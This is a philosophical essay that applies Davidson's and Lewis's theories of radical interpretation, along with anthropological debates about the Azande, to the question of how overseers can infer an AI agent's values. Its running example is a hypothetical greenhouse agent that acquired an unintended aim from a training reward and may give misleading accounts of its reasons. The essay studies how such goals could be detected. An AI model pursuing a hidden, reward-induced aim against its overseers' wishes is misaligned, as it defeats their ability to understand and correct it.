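Davidson's argument depends most on step 5, which fits awkwardly with the rest of his work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that Tarski took translation for granted to define truth, and that Davidson reversed this, taking truth for granted to explain meaning. But if interpreters can use their understanding of truth to work out what a stranger means, they seem to have that understanding before they have a translation. That makes it less obvious that "true but untranslatable" is an empty description. The argument for step 6 does not rely on Tarski, and it is the part that Davidson carried over to values.

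### From beliefs to values

Davidson extended the argument to evaluations in *Expressing Evaluations*, his 1984 Lindley Lecture, and in *The Objectivity of Values* (1995). By evaluations he meant attitudes such as wanting something, cherishing it or holding it to be right. An interpreter has no independent access to what a stranger wants, so she has to find objects that affect them both and start by assuming that these cause similar desires in them, just as she assumes that they cause similar beliefs.

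She also has to describe the stranger's desires in her own sentences, and Davidson held that the role of those sentences in her own thinking determines what they mean. Suppose she says the stranger wants rain. She connects rain with wet ground, growing crops and spoiled picnics, and she can see why someone might want it or dread it. If the stranger cared about none of the things that rain brings, and did nothing that rain would make sensible, she would start to doubt that he wanted rain. So when she attributes a desire to him, she places it among desires that she has or could have.

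Davidson still left room for disagreement. He thought that an interpreter could accept larger differences in preferences than in beliefs, and he ruled out no particular preference in advance. The best overall interpretation may even be that the stranger is delighted by a fact the interpreter hates. But differences over general principles are usually harder to make sense of than differences over particular acts, and the more basic a norm is to understanding someone, the less meaning we can give to the claim that they reject it.

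In *The Objectivity of Values*, Davidson goes further and claims that if a difference in values can't be explained by ignorance or confusion, it isn't genuine, and the interpreter has probably made a mistake. He expected people who knew all the relevant facts and fully understood one another to agree on their basic values. He thought two people need common standards before either can be right or wrong in a dispute, but not that their agreement makes those values correct. He also repeats Bruce Chatwin's story that Charles Darwin thought the people of Patagonia were brutes who spoke in grunts, but the missionary Thomas Bridges later found that their language had a complex structure and a large vocabulary. An observer who finds no moral ideas in a people may not have learned their language.

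### Solving for meaning, belief and desire together

People's choices depend on their beliefs and desires, and the sentences they accept depend on their beliefs and on what the sentences mean. A radical interpreter starts without knowing a speaker's beliefs, desires or meanings, and so needs evidence that does not presuppose them. In the Lindley Lecture and in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* (1980), Davidson proposed starting with which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true, since an interpreter can discover this without knowing what either sentence means.

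Frank Ramsey had shown how to calculate the strengths of someone's beliefs and desires from their choices among gambles. But an interpreter has to translate a speaker's sentence before she can tell that the speaker takes it to describe a gamble. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory avoids this difficulty by assigning a probability and a desirability to propositions. Davidson applied Jeffrey's theory to untranslated sentences instead of propositions.

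The desirability of a sentence is, roughly, how welcome the news would be that it is true. Nobody is pleased or sorry to learn that it will either snow tomorrow or not, so tautologies like this have a desirability of 0. A tautology of this form also covers two cases, that *s* is true and that it isn't, and its desirability is the average of theirs, weighted by probability:

0 = *P*(*s*) *D*(*s*) + *P*(not *s*) *D*(not *s*).

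Here *P* is probability and *D* is desirability. It follows that a sentence and its negation can't both be more desirable than a tautology, or both less desirable. The interpreter can then proceed in four steps.

1. She identifies the speaker's expression for "not both", written "|". If she has the right expression, *s*|*s* means "not *s*", and *x*|(*x*|*x*) is a tautology, where *x* is itself a compound such as *t*|*u*. She checks that the speaker never ranks both *s* and *s*|*s* above this compound, or both below it. Davidson argued that, if the expression is a truth-functional connective and the speaker is not indifferent to everything, only "not both" will pass. She can define "and", "or" and "not" from it.

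2. She works out how probable the speaker thinks each sentence is. Rearranging the equation gives

   *P*(*s*) = 1 / (1 − *D*(*s*)/*D*(not *s*)).

Davidson imagines a person who would be equally pleased to learn either that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow or that they will find a quarter in the street. Suppose both sentences have a desirability of 1, while their negations have desirabilities of −999 and −0.01. The sentences then have probabilities of 0.999 and about 0.01. The interpreter can't observe these numbers, but she can see that the speaker would much rather miss the quarter than have the war. When two sentences are equally welcome, the one with the worse negation is more probable, and the interpreter can build a scale from enough comparisons of this kind.

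3. She connects the sentences to the world. If the speaker gives a sentence a high probability when the coffee is ready and a low one when it isn't, she tries "The coffee is ready" as a translation. If he hears a patter on the roof and becomes more confident of another sentence, that sentence may be about rain. She interprets more theoretical words by finding out what the speaker counts as evidence for applying them.

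4. She reads off his beliefs and desires. She already knows how probable and how desirable he finds each sentence, and now she also knows what the sentences mean.

Davidson wanted to show that understanding people in this way is possible in principle, and that the patterns of rational thought make it possible. He did not think that anyone learns to understand people this way.

The solution isn't unique. In Jeffrey's theory, a different set of desirabilities can account for the same preferences if the probabilities change to match. For example, one interpretation might give *s* and its negation a probability of 0.5 each and desirabilities of 1 and −1. Another can give *s* a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of ⅔, and its negation a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of −2. The weighted average is 0 in both cases, and if the interpreter adjusts every other sentence by the same rule,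 all the preferences stay the same. Davidson thought this amount of indeterminacy was appropriate. But an overseer may care whether an agent fully expects something or merely dreads its absence, and here the overseer could not determine which from the agent's preferences alone.

### Cooper on calling something a morality

In 1978, the philosopher David Cooper applied Davidson's argument to morality. Before an interpreter can report that another society has a strange morality, she has to identify some of its beliefs as moral beliefs rather than beliefs about etiquette or hygiene. According to Cooper, she can do this only if they largely agree with her own moral beliefs. If a code had no rules about killing, cruelty or broken promises, but strict rules about which foot to put through a doorway first, she would have no reason to call it a morality. Cooper concluded that moralities cannot differ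 radically.

This limits what the interpreter may call a morality, but perhaps not how much people's priorities can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply to such arguments. If the concept of morality has enough content to exclude deep disagreement, many societies may not use it at all, and that would itself be a deep difference. The people with the doorway code might organise their lives around it and sacrifice a great deal for it, and they would still have a value system even if it did not count as a morality.

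Philippa Foot's argument about particular virtues faces a similar difficulty. She held that not just anything could count as courage. If courage means facing difficulty for the sake of some good, nearly everyone values it, but warriors and pacifists will find it in very different acts. If it means a soldier's readiness to face death in battle, pacifists can understand it and still reject it.

### Manufactured agreement

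Davidson accepted that an interpreter finds some agreement because she assumes it. He described shared norms of basic logic as "an inescapable artifact of interpretation", since she would not translate a word as "and" unless the speaker used it as she does. But he denied that this distorts the speaker's thoughts. Distortion would require some other idea of what beliefs and desires are really like, and he thought we had none. He also distinguished charity from kindness. An interpreter can attribute selfish or cruel motives to someone, but only after making sense of most of what they believe and want.

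The strength of this reply depends on whether interpretationism is true. If beliefs are structures in the brain, as Fodor thinks, an interpretation can be charitable and still wrong about what a person believes.

Even an interpretationist might worry that, on Davidson's account, an interpreter can never discover that someone simply cares about something else. If every unexplained difference is a sign of bad interpretation, she will keep revising her translation or put the difference down to ignorance. Davidson may be right that she should try these explanations first, but it doesn't follow that one of them must succeed. He also admitted that it was hard to say exactly where agreement matters most, so two charitable interpreters could disagree about when to stop looking for such explanations.

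### Is agreement about facts enough?

Another objection is that the unified theory never requires the speaker to want what the interpreter wants. Its first two steps require the speaker's preferences to be coherent, and its third requires the two people to agree about when it is raining and when the coffee is ready. Once the interpreter has translated "The coffee is ready", she can discover that the speaker hates coffee, and it seems she could make equally strange discoveries about everything else he wants. Davidson says that Ramsey's theory requires rationality in the pattern of a person's values, "not in his particular and ultimate values".

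Myers (2004), in *Finding Value in Davidson*, explains that Davidson also needs the claim that a principle of charity must govern desires as well as beliefs. Davidson's main reason for this claim was that beliefs and desires have the same sentences as their objects. A translation that gives a speaker sensible beliefs but bizarre desires may therefore be a bad one, so the interpreter should consider both the beliefs and the desires before choosing a translation. An interpreter also needs to know something about a speaker's purposes to tell whether he accepts a sentence or is joking, lying or reciting.

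This shows that desires are relevant evidence, but not that an interpreter must share most of them. Someone who doesn't find a joke funny can still easily recognise the joker's purposes. The parallel between belief and desire is also imperfect. A dog in plain view should cause any competent observer to believe a dog is there, but whether it causes them to want it nearer depends on what they are like. Human beings have similar bodies and needs, so an interpreter has some reason to expect similar desires in them, but less reason to expect such desires in something that does not eat, age or feel cold.

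The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related reply, which likens moral concepts to "amusing" rather than "tree". When people laugh at different things, we do not immediately suspect a mistranslation. Davidson believed his argument covered evaluations as well as factual beliefs, but it may cover only very basic evaluations and leave room for large differences beyond them.

Some later interpretationists do not rely on charity about desires. In *Knowledge and Content*, Siantonas (2023) argues that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one on which the agent is best disposed to gain knowledge. He considers only beliefs, and argues that this puts his theory at no disadvantage, even in explaining moral concepts. If he is right, an interpreter could work out what an agent's words mean without assuming anything about whether its aims resemble hers.

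### Minds nobody can interpret

Davidson's argument may also show only what interpreters can recognise, not what minds can exist. He considers a chain of languages in which we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them. But the Saturnians might understand the Plutonians perfectly well despite our doubts.

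In the Lindley Lecture, Davidson rejects the distinction between what we can recognise and what there is. He says that if we could not understand a creature even in principle in terms of our own beliefs, values and ways of communicating, it would be "a creature without what we mean by 'thoughts'" rather than one with radically different thoughts. His reason is that we have no concept of belief or desire apart from their role in interpreting others.

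Davidson can't rely simply on the claim that what nobody can check is neither true nor false, because he rejects a similar argument elsewhere. Michael Dummett had suggested that if a person died without ever facing danger, it might be neither true nor false that they were brave, since nobody could find out. Davidson agreed that it might be neither, but denied that the lack of any way to check was the reason. His case about minds therefore depends on his account of what the word "thought" means. Someone who accepts that account can still suppose that an uninterpretable system has states that store information and guide its actions towards some result, and Davidson would object only to calling those states beliefs and desires.

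### What charity allows the greenhouse agent

Davidson would first ask whether the greenhouse agent has a language, because he held that beliefs and desires depend on having one. If the agent only moves pots, its network may represent separated colours as a target, but on his view it does not want the colours separated. Fluent speech would not be enough. Marcia Cavell's introduction to Davidson's papers explains that he objected to Turing's test, in which a computer must pass as human in a written conversation, because the questioner cannot observe how the computer's words connect with the world. An agent that talks with the staff about pots it handles every day would have a better claim to mean something by its words.

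Suppose the agent uses a code the staff can't read. They find a sentence to which it gives a high probability whenever two pots of the same colour touch, and they learn that it would rather have this sentence false than have a slightly larger crop. The preference remains after they show it good evidence that colour has no bearing on disease. If the agent also wants the plants alive, the pots upright and the pipes unblocked, charity doesn't require the staff to explain the preference away, because Davidson allows this sort of local difference when so much else is familiar.

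The case changes if the agent's other preferences are equally strange. By the principle of charity, the staff should then doubt their translation and, if no translation makes the agent mostly sensible, stop attributing thoughts to it. The agent would be no less dangerous, so they would still have to predict what it would do from what they knew about its design and training.

Even the single odd preference raises a problem for Davidson, because he says unexplained differences in value point to a mistake by the interpreter. The staff might find that separating colours earned a reward in the simulator where the agent was trained. That would explain why the agent wants the arrangement, but it would not trace the difference to ignorance or confusion, or show the staff anything good about keeping like colours apart.

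## Grandy and Lewis: the subject must make sense, not agree

If the staff traced the greenhouse agent's preference to a reward in its simulator, they would at least understand how an agent could come to want like colours kept apart. Richard Grandy argued in 1973 that interpreters should look for this kind of explanation rather than agreement. David Lewis developed a related view over the next two decades. He still thought an interpreter had to presume some shared values, but he made much more allowance for the subject's history.

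### Grandy's principle of humanity

Grandy thought that people translate one another mainly to predict behaviour. As Siantonas (2023) reconstructs the argument, we learn from a translation what someone believes and wants, and so what they are likely to do. We can't observe their beliefs and desires directly, but we know how our own fit together, so we can ask what we would think, say and do in their position. Grandy called this the principle of humanity. An interpreter who follows it should be able to make sense of the subject's errors and aims, even if she doesn't share them.

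In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man is not a philosopher, but there is a philosopher drinking a martini in the garden, out of sight. The better interpretation is that Paul has said something false about the man he is looking at. In his place, we might easily mistake that man for a philosopher, but we wouldn't have any beliefs about the man in the garden, whom Paul has never seen or heard of. An interpreter who wanted to make as many of Paul's statements true as possible would instead take him to mean the man in the garden.

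The principle also counts against translations that attribute bizarre combinations of attitudes. Siantonas imagines a bridegroom who wants to dance with his bride but thinks he will look clumsy. We can guess that he will dance, because we know how much a wedding matters. If a translation implied that he wanted to dance with an abacus and believed doing so would halve Leeds United's shots on goal, we would have no idea what he would do next, and Grandy thought such a translation would be useless.

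Davidson also allowed for explicable mistakes, so the two differ partly in emphasis. The difference shows in Davidson's suggestion that perhaps nobody has ever really believed the earth is flat, since someone so wrong about the earth may not be thinking about the earth at all. Siantonas replies that the belief was reasonable before people had evidence against it, such as the different stars visible from distant places, and that Aristotle argued against thinkers who held it. Under the principle of humanity, an interpreter can accept that those thinkers believed the earth was flat.

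Grandy's method is harder to apply to an AI. A member of the greenhouse staff can ask what she would conclude from the agent's evidence. But if she imagines being in the agent's position while keeping her own aims, she will never find a reason to separate colours for its own sake. If she also imagines having had the agent's training, she needs to know what that training does to an agent's aims, which is what she was trying to find out.

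### Lewis's six constraints

Lewis separated the part of this that concerns evidence from the part that concerns aims. In *Radical Interpretation*, he asks how the physical facts about Karl determine three things: Karl's beliefs and desires as we would state them, the same beliefs and desires as Karl would state them, and what Karl's sentences mean. Lewis proposes six constraints on the answer.

1. Charity: Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, in the interpreter's opinion, with allowances for the life he has led.
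2. Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for the way his body moves. If his arm goes up, raising it should have had at least as high an expected utility as his other options. (An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable Karl thinks they are.)
3. Truthfulness: Karl and the people he talks to should have a convention of speaking truthfully. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid uttering it when there is no lion, believe there is a lion when he hears it, and expect the others to do likewise.
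4. Generativity: a finite and reasonably simple set of rules should give the meanings of Karl's sentences.
5. Manifestation: Karl should normally be disposed to say what he believes, unless he has a special reason to deceive people or keep a secret.
6. Triangle: Karl should have the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis took these constraints from common sense and thought they partly define what beliefs, desires and meanings are. He admitted that some of the constraints might be redundant and that he might have missed others. He anticipated the complaint that Charity relies on the interpreter's own opinion of what Karl ought to think, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

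A crude version of Charity would give Karl the interpreter's own beliefs and desires wherever possible. Lewis preferred a version that requires only a common starting point. There must be one method of learning from evidence, and one set of basic values, that would approximately produce both people's attitudes:

our evidence → shared method → our beliefs → shared values → our desires

Karl's evidence → shared method → Karl's beliefs → shared values → Karl's desires

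Basic values are what someone wants for its own sake. Two people who share them may still want very different things, because different evidence has led them to different beliefs. Lewis added "approximately" because training can also affect the starting point. Karl may not have learned to beware of hasty generalisations, and he may have learned to like raw eel. We can't work out from common sense exactly how training produces such effects, so Lewis advised against applying the principle too strictly.

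This version of Charity can help an interpreter find a value she doesn't share. In the earlier example, the greenhouse agent moved a pot whenever 10*p* + *w* was greater than 2, where *p* was its estimate of the chance of an outbreak and *w* was how much it valued separation for its own sake. Suppose outbreaks followed in 30 of the 100 cases in its training record where two red pots touched. Anyone learning from that record in the ordinary way would put *p* at about 0.3. That makes 10*p* about 3, which is enough to explain the move, so the staff can suppose that *w* is 0 and that the agent shares their values. But if outbreaks followed in only 5 of the 100 cases, *p* should be about 0.05 and 10*p* only about 0.5. An agent that still moves the pot must either have a *w* greater than about 1.5 or learn from evidence differently from the staff.

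Charity counts against both of these conclusions, and Lewis doesn't explain which an interpreter should prefer. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour face a similar choice, and they can't always resolve it by observing more behaviour.

### The order of interpretation

Lewis first describes a procedure modelled on Davidson's. The interpreter uses Charity to guess Karl's beliefs, and works out which sentences he accepts from what he is disposed to say. She then assigns meanings to his sentences, revising her guesses about his beliefs as she goes. After that, she infers his desires from his behaviour, and repeats the process if the results change her earlier conclusions. Lewis thought this procedure relied too heavily on language and neglected what Karl's other behaviour shows about his beliefs.

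He preferred a procedure with three steps.

1. The interpreter uses Rationalization and Charity to work out all of Karl's beliefs and desires from his behaviour and his history of evidence. She treats his speech as one more kind of behaviour to explain.
2. She uses Truthfulness and Generativity to work out what his sentences mean, given what he believes and wants when he speaks.
3. She uses Triangle to state his beliefs and desires in his own language. Manifestation should then hold automatically.

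If separating these steps would lose information, Lewis would have been content to consider complete interpretations all at once and see which best met the six constraints. He cared less about the order than about the constraints, because he was asking what makes an interpretation correct.

The order does matter to an overseer. Suppose the greenhouse agent writes that it separates colours to prevent disease. Under the first procedure, this is early evidence of what it believes. Under the second, the staff first use everything the agent does to work out what it believes and wants, and only then decide whether the statement means what it seems to mean. The second procedure also implies that an agent without a language could have beliefs and desires, which Davidson denied. But it is less helpful with a chatbot, since almost everything a chatbot does is speech.

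### Contrived desires

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis reorganised his theory into principles of fit and principles of humanity. Fit connects attitudes to evidence and behaviour. In his simplified version, an interpretation consists of a probability *P*(*w*) and a desirability *U*(*w*) for every possible world *w*. It fits the subject if, whatever evidence *e* the subject received, it would then choose an action *b* with the highest value of

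Σ *P*(*w* | *e* and *b*) *U*(*w*),

where the sum covers all possible worlds. This covers evidence that the subject never actually receives. It still isn't enough, because the perverse interpretation described earlier, on which the greenhouse agent expects the crop to burn and is glad of it, fits just as well as the sensible one.

The principles of humanity are supposed to rule out such interpretations. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, identifies three kinds of principle in Lewis's writings. The first limits what a subject can want for its own sake, so that a basic craving for a saucer of mud, for example, makes no sense. The second limits what it can find plausible before seeing any evidence. The third counts against contrived contents, meaning things nobody could think about or want except through an artificial definition. One of Lewis's examples is a basic desire for a long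 life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case for a life lasting an even number of weeks.

The third limit depends on Lewis's claim that some properties are more natural than others. A natural property groups things that really resemble one another. Being green is fairly natural, but being "grue", which means green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, is not. Lewis thought subjects are more likely to have attitudes about natural properties than about unnatural ones.

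Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, explains why interpretation would be too easy without some such restriction. Hilary Putnam showed that if a word can stand for any collection of things, some assignment of meanings will make any consistent theory true, almost regardless of what the world is like. Suppose the greenhouse agent reports that pot 12 is red when it is blue. An interpreter could avoid finding a mistake by taking "red" to mean "red, or identical with pot 12". Similar adjustments would remove its other errors, and nothing it reported could ever be false. Requiring words to stand for reasonably natural properties rules out this reinterpretation, so the agent can be wrong about pot 12.

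Putnam replied that any proposed restriction is just another piece of theory, and an interpreter can reinterpret the word "natural" as easily as the word "red". Lewis answered that a correct interpretation has to conform to the restriction, whether or not the subject accepts it or even has a word for it. Stalnaker finds this persuasive, but Lewis worked out his solution for languages, and Stalnaker doubts that it carries over to thoughts unless thoughts are like sentences.

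### Does the rule exclude alien values?

Without a rule of this sort, no one could attribute any particular values to anything. But the rule might also exclude alien values by definition, because Lewis thought his constraints partly defined what desires are. He couldn't avoid this problem the way Colin McGinn did for a similar principle, which held that interpreters have to assume their subjects trust their own experience. According to Siantonas, McGinn added that a being who distrusted all its experience would be impossible to interpret, but might still exist.

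The limit on contrived contents does little to exclude alien values. Lewis thought that the world, not human interests, determines which properties are natural. A reading at one infrared wavelength may well be more natural than human colour categories, so an agent could want pots sorted by it even though no person would. The limit does favour honesty over Carlsmith's "schmonesty", but only if both interpretations fit. If the agent would follow schmonesty in some situation where the two differ, honesty fits the agent less well, and Lewis put fit first. Elliott stresses that the principles of humanity are presumptions that evidence can override, and that they mainly serve to break ties.

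The limit on basic desires is more of a threat, because it comes from the common-sense psychology that people use to understand one another. Wanting to keep things of the same colour apart, for no further reason, is almost as strange as wanting a saucer of mud. An interpreter would therefore attribute a more familiar desire whenever both fitted the behaviour equally well.

An interpreter can nearly always construct such a tie. Suppose the agent keeps separating colours whatever the staff show it about disease. On one interpretation, it learns normally and values the arrangement. On another, it values only yield but has been certain from the start that letting the colours touch does harm no instrument can detect. Both interpretations predict the same behaviour whatever evidence the agent sees. The first gives the agent a strange desire, and the second gives it a strange view of what is plausible.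 Lewis's principles count against both, but he never specified how to weigh one kind of strangeness against the other.

So the rule doesn't automatically favour familiar values, but it may leave the agent's values indeterminate. Elliott notes that Lewis expected common-sense psychology to be mostly indefinite about unusual cases, because people developed it for everyday use. An AI may be such a case. Elliott also reads the shared values in Lewis's early paper as those common to human beings, and thinks Lewis would have allowed Martians to have different ones. If the limits on what a subject can want depend on what kind of thing it is, human common sense may place few limits on what an AI can want.

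### What Lewis did not claim

Elliott argues that many critics attack views Lewis didn't hold, largely because they rely on the 1974 paper. Lewis thought that beliefs and desires were inner states that cause behaviour, but some readers wrongly take him to say that having them is just a matter of behaving in certain ways. He later called his early paper "too behaviouristic". He compared giving beliefs and desires contents to giving temperatures numbers. A temperature doesn't represent a number, but numbers help us keep track of which things are hotter than others. Likewise, describing a state as the desire for a good crop records what usually causes it and what it usually causes. An overseer who accepts this view has to find a state in the greenhouse agent with the usual causes and effects of a desire, and predicting the agent's movements is only part of that work.

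Another mistake is to treat Charity and Rationalization as independent. Anandi Hattiangadi compares them to two voters. One ranks interpretations of Karl by how well they fit his evidence, and the other by how well they fit his behaviour. Elliott objects that neither voter would consider what Karl would have done given different evidence. Karl may be afraid of clowns even if he never sees one, because he would run away if he did. Similarly, how the greenhouse agent would respond to a textbook on plant disease is part of what its desires are, even if nobody ever shows it the textbook.

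Lewis required interpreters to make a subject only rational enough to make sense, though critics often assume he wanted the subject made as rational as possible. He warned against making people too rational. The greenhouse agent's behaviour is irrational if it wants yield but misjudges the drawbacks of moving pots, and perfectly rational if it wants the colours kept apart. An interpreter who always chose the most rational interpretation would tend to mistake bad planning for alien values.

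Lewis did not think that a subject's preferences alone determine its beliefs and desires. Davidson's method relied on preferences, and several combinations of probability and desirability fit the same preferences equally well. Lewis could narrow these down by also asking which probabilities a reasonable subject would have reached from the evidence it had seen.

### Williams on substantive rationality

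Robert Williams starts from Lewis's theory but, according to Siantonas, holds that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one that makes its actions most substantively rational, given its experiences. To be substantively rational, beliefs and desires must fit together and be supported by good reasons. Someone who has been standing in the rain for an hour ought to believe it is raining, even if denying it would be consistent with everything else they believe.

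The implications for alien values depend on which aims an agent can have good reason to pursue. If any consistent aim is acceptable, the greenhouse agent can rationally want to keep like colours apart. If the aim must be worthwhile in some way, interpreting the agent as trying to protect the crop has an advantage, provided that its experience gives it some reason to fear disease. Siantonas thinks that Williams's theory is flexible enough to avoid most objections, but only because it leaves open what substantive rationality requires. He concludes that the theory still needs a plausible account of those requirements.

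Elliott raises a different difficulty. Williams discusses an imaginary "option-fatalist", who is always certain that the action she then takes is the only one possible. Whatever she does is the best of her options, because she thinks she has no others. Anyone's behaviour would fit this interpretation. To exclude it, Williams proposes to establish an agent's experiences and options before working out its beliefs and desires. Elliott thinks it is better to work out all of these together, and that a reasonable subject with normal experience would not become an option-fatalist anyway.

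### The subject's kind

Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, added that he had been wrong to consider Karl on his own. If Karl is in a state that usually works as a desire for fame in human beings, then he wants fame, even if this isn't the best interpretation of his own behaviour. In the same way, the defective calculator still has a certain number in its register. Lewis should instead have looked for the best scheme for interpreting Karl's whole kind. A scheme assigns beliefs and desires to any member of the kind on the basis of its current physical state. The best scheme meets the constraints best overall, across all members, all times and some circumstances that never arose.

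Lewis wanted to allow that a mental state could occasionally fail to have its usual effects, as it might in someone who is paralysed. He also wanted Karl's desires to be states of Karl, not facts about other people. His compromise was that Karl's desire is a state inside him, but whether it is a desire for fame depends partly on others of his kind. Exceptions have to be rare, because a state that usually failed to work like a desire for fame would not be one.

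If several schemes tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those schemes disagree. Lewis suggested that we could then attribute to him only the attitudes that all the best schemes give him or, more daringly, every attitude that any of them gives him. Suppose one scheme has the greenhouse agent valuing healthy plants and separated colours, and another has it valuing healthy plants and falsely believing that colour spreads disease. By the cautious method, the staff would say only that it values healthy plants. When choosing precautions, they have more reason to use the daring method and prepare for both possibilities.

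### What kind of thing is an AI?

Lewis was writing about people and calculators, and his theory doesn't directly settle what kind an AI belongs to. Suppose the greenhouse company trained ten networks with the same data and rewards, each from a different random starting point, and only one learned to separate colours. The company then installed a thousand copies of that network. The relevant kind could be a single run of one copy, everything that runs on the same weights (the numbers in a network that training adjusts), all ten networks, or a character that a network plays.

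If the kind is a single run, the staff have little basis for calling any of the agent's behaviour a malfunction. If a faulty memory chip made one copy start throwing pots on the floor, the staff would have to look for an aim that the throwing served. But Lewis also counts what a subject would have done in other circumstances. The same run would have used the same weights if given different evidence, so this option is close to treating the weights as the kind.

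The weights are the closest match to Lewis's calculators. Every copy has the same internal structure, so a given state normally has the same effects in all of them. By this standard, throwing pots is a defect but separating colours is not. If some internal state regularly leads the copies to separate colours and responds to evidence as a desire would, it may well count as a desire for separated colours under the best scheme. The odd result of training would then be normal for the kind.

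If the kind is the whole family, colour separation is an exception, since nine of the ten networks don't do it. But Lewis's scheme assigns attitudes to physical states, and networks trained from different random starting points generally don't use corresponding parts for the same purposes. The other nine may therefore have no state comparable to the one that drives the tenth. Lewis wrote that if human hardware turned out to differ vastly from one person to the next, Karl's kind might contain only Karl and the versions of him that might have existed. By the same reasoning, the ten networks may not form a kind at all. A network and a slightly retrained version of it more plausibly belong to the same kind, because most of their structure is the same.

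Interpreting an agent as a member of a broad kind can also make predictions worse. A defective calculator may hold the right number and still display the wrong one. Similarly, staff who relied on what was normal for the family would be surprised every time the tenth network moved a pot. To predict its behaviour, they need to interpret it by its own weights. Comparing it with the other nine is more useful for learning whether their training method tends to produce agents that separate colours.

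An agent that plays different characters raises a different problem. Suppose a language model separates colours when its instructions describe it as a fussy head gardener, but not when they describe it as a thrifty one. The two descriptions put the network into different states, and a single scheme for the weights could assign different desires to each state, just as one scheme for human beings can assign different desires to the same person at different times, so the staff wouldn't need to treat the two gardeners as different kinds of thing.

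But they would still have to decide whose desires these are. An actor playing Iago wants to give a good performance, not to ruin Othello. The network might want only to play whichever gardener its instructions describe, or it might acquire the fussy gardener's love of order whenever it plays that part. The staff could test this by giving it a chance to stay in character at the expense of the arrangement. If both interpretations fitted everything it did and would do, and met Lewis's other constraints equally well, there would be no fact about whether the network itself wanted the colours kept apart.

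## The Azande and Captain Cook: how much sense an outsider should find

Anthropologists have disagreed for decades about how much sense an interpreter should expect to find in strangers. The question arises whether she looks for agreement, as Davidson advised, or for explicable errors, as Grandy advised. Two of the longest disputes among anthropologists are about witchcraft among the Azande of central Africa and what Hawaiians believed about Captain James Cook in 1779.

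### Witchcraft and the poison oracle

E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande in the late 1920s and wrote *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937) about their beliefs. The Azande believed that some people have a witchcraft substance in their bellies and can use it to harm others from a distance. They blamed witchcraft for most misfortunes, but they also accepted ordinary causes. When an old granary collapsed on people resting in its shade, everyone knew that termites had eaten the supports. They used witchcraft to explain why it collapsed just when those people were underneath, which a European would put down to chance.

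A Zande man who suspected a neighbour of making his wife ill could consult the poison oracle. His assistant gave a chicken some poison from a forest creeper, and the man told the poison to kill the bird if the neighbour was guilty. They then poisoned a second chicken and told the poison to spare it if the neighbour was guilty. The man had a verdict only if one bird died and the other lived. If both died or both lived, Azande might say that someone had gathered the wrong plant, broken a taboo or interfered by witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard gave 22 reasons why they did not notice that their magic was futile. He also ran his own household by the oracle while living there, and found it as satisfactory as any other method he knew.

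Azande beliefs about inheriting witchcraft seemed to lead to a contradiction. Azande said that a man inherits witchcraft from his father and a woman from her mother, and that they could find the witchcraft substance by opening a dead person's belly. All the men of a Zande clan trace their descent through men to a single ancestor. If one of them is a witch, his father must have been one too, and so on back to the founder, which makes every man in the clan a witch. By the same reasoning, if one man has no witchcraft, no man in the clan has any. If autopsies in every clan found the substance in some men but not in others, they would therefore prove both that all men are witches and that none are. Evans-Pritchard reported that Azande saw the sense of this argument but did not accept its conclusion. In practice, they suspected only a known witch's close relatives on his father's side. He thought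 they had no theoretical interest in the problem and were never in a situation that forced them to solve it.

Evans-Pritchard did not think this made the Azande less intelligent than Europeans. He pointed out that he knew very little meteorology and believed rain had physical causes only because everyone around him did. He called reasoning logical if its conclusions followed from its premises, and scientific if its premises were also true. A potter who examines a broken pot for a flaw in the clay is reasoning both logically and scientifically. A sick man who believes that witches cause illness, and asks an oracle which witch is to blame, is reasoning logically but not scientifically.

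### Winch's objection

The philosopher Peter Winch admired Evans-Pritchard's work, but in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964) he objected to the claim that scientific ideas agree with reality and magical ones do not. Winch argued that people learn what counts as agreeing with reality by taking part in a practice. For example, a visitor who knows no physics can't describe the result of an advanced experiment in terms that bear on the hypothesis. In the Bible, God rebukes Job for losing sight of God's reality, and Winch thought it absurd to suppose an experiment could have corrected Job's mistake.

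Winch denied that this made every belief as good as any other. He agreed that people must be able to check their ideas against something independent, and that some demand for consistency applies everywhere. But he thought an outsider could learn what consistency requires only by studying the way of life around a practice. He also accepted that Europeans can call a Black Mass irrational, because nobody can understand it without understanding the Christian Mass it perverts. He argued that Zande magic does not depend on European science in this way, so Europeans have no comparable basis for judging it.

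Winch suggested that Zande rites may express a recognition that much of life is beyond anyone's control, and may give people ways to deal with resentment and go on living together after a disaster. If so, they are more like prayers than failed attempts to make crops grow.

Winch treated the contradiction about inheritance similarly, comparing it to a game in which somebody discovers a trick that always lets the first player win. Once the players know the trick, the game is pointless. But Azande who heard the argument about clans kept their beliefs about witchcraft. Winch took this as a sign that they had never meant those beliefs as a theory, which a contradiction would ruin.

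### Standards that everyone shares

Winch was partly responding to Alasdair MacIntyre, who had written in 1962 that an explanation of why some societies accept certain standards as rational should begin with the fact that those standards are rational. In 1967, MacIntyre added an argument about translation. Suppose a Zande asserts that there are witches and a European sceptic says that there are none. If the sceptic is not denying what the Zande asserts, "There are witches" is a bad translation of the Zande's sentence. So anyone who can translate the sentence must also be able to deny it.

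In *Different cultures, different rationalities?*, Lukes (2000) recalls making a similar reply to Winch in 1967. He argued that any people with a language must share with us some basic logic and the idea that a true statement corresponds to reality. If they didn't, we would have no grounds for saying that they had beliefs at all. Other standards, such as which beliefs may go together and what counts as a good reason for an action, depend on context. But only the shared standards allow an interpreter to see that a belief falls short and ask why people hold it.

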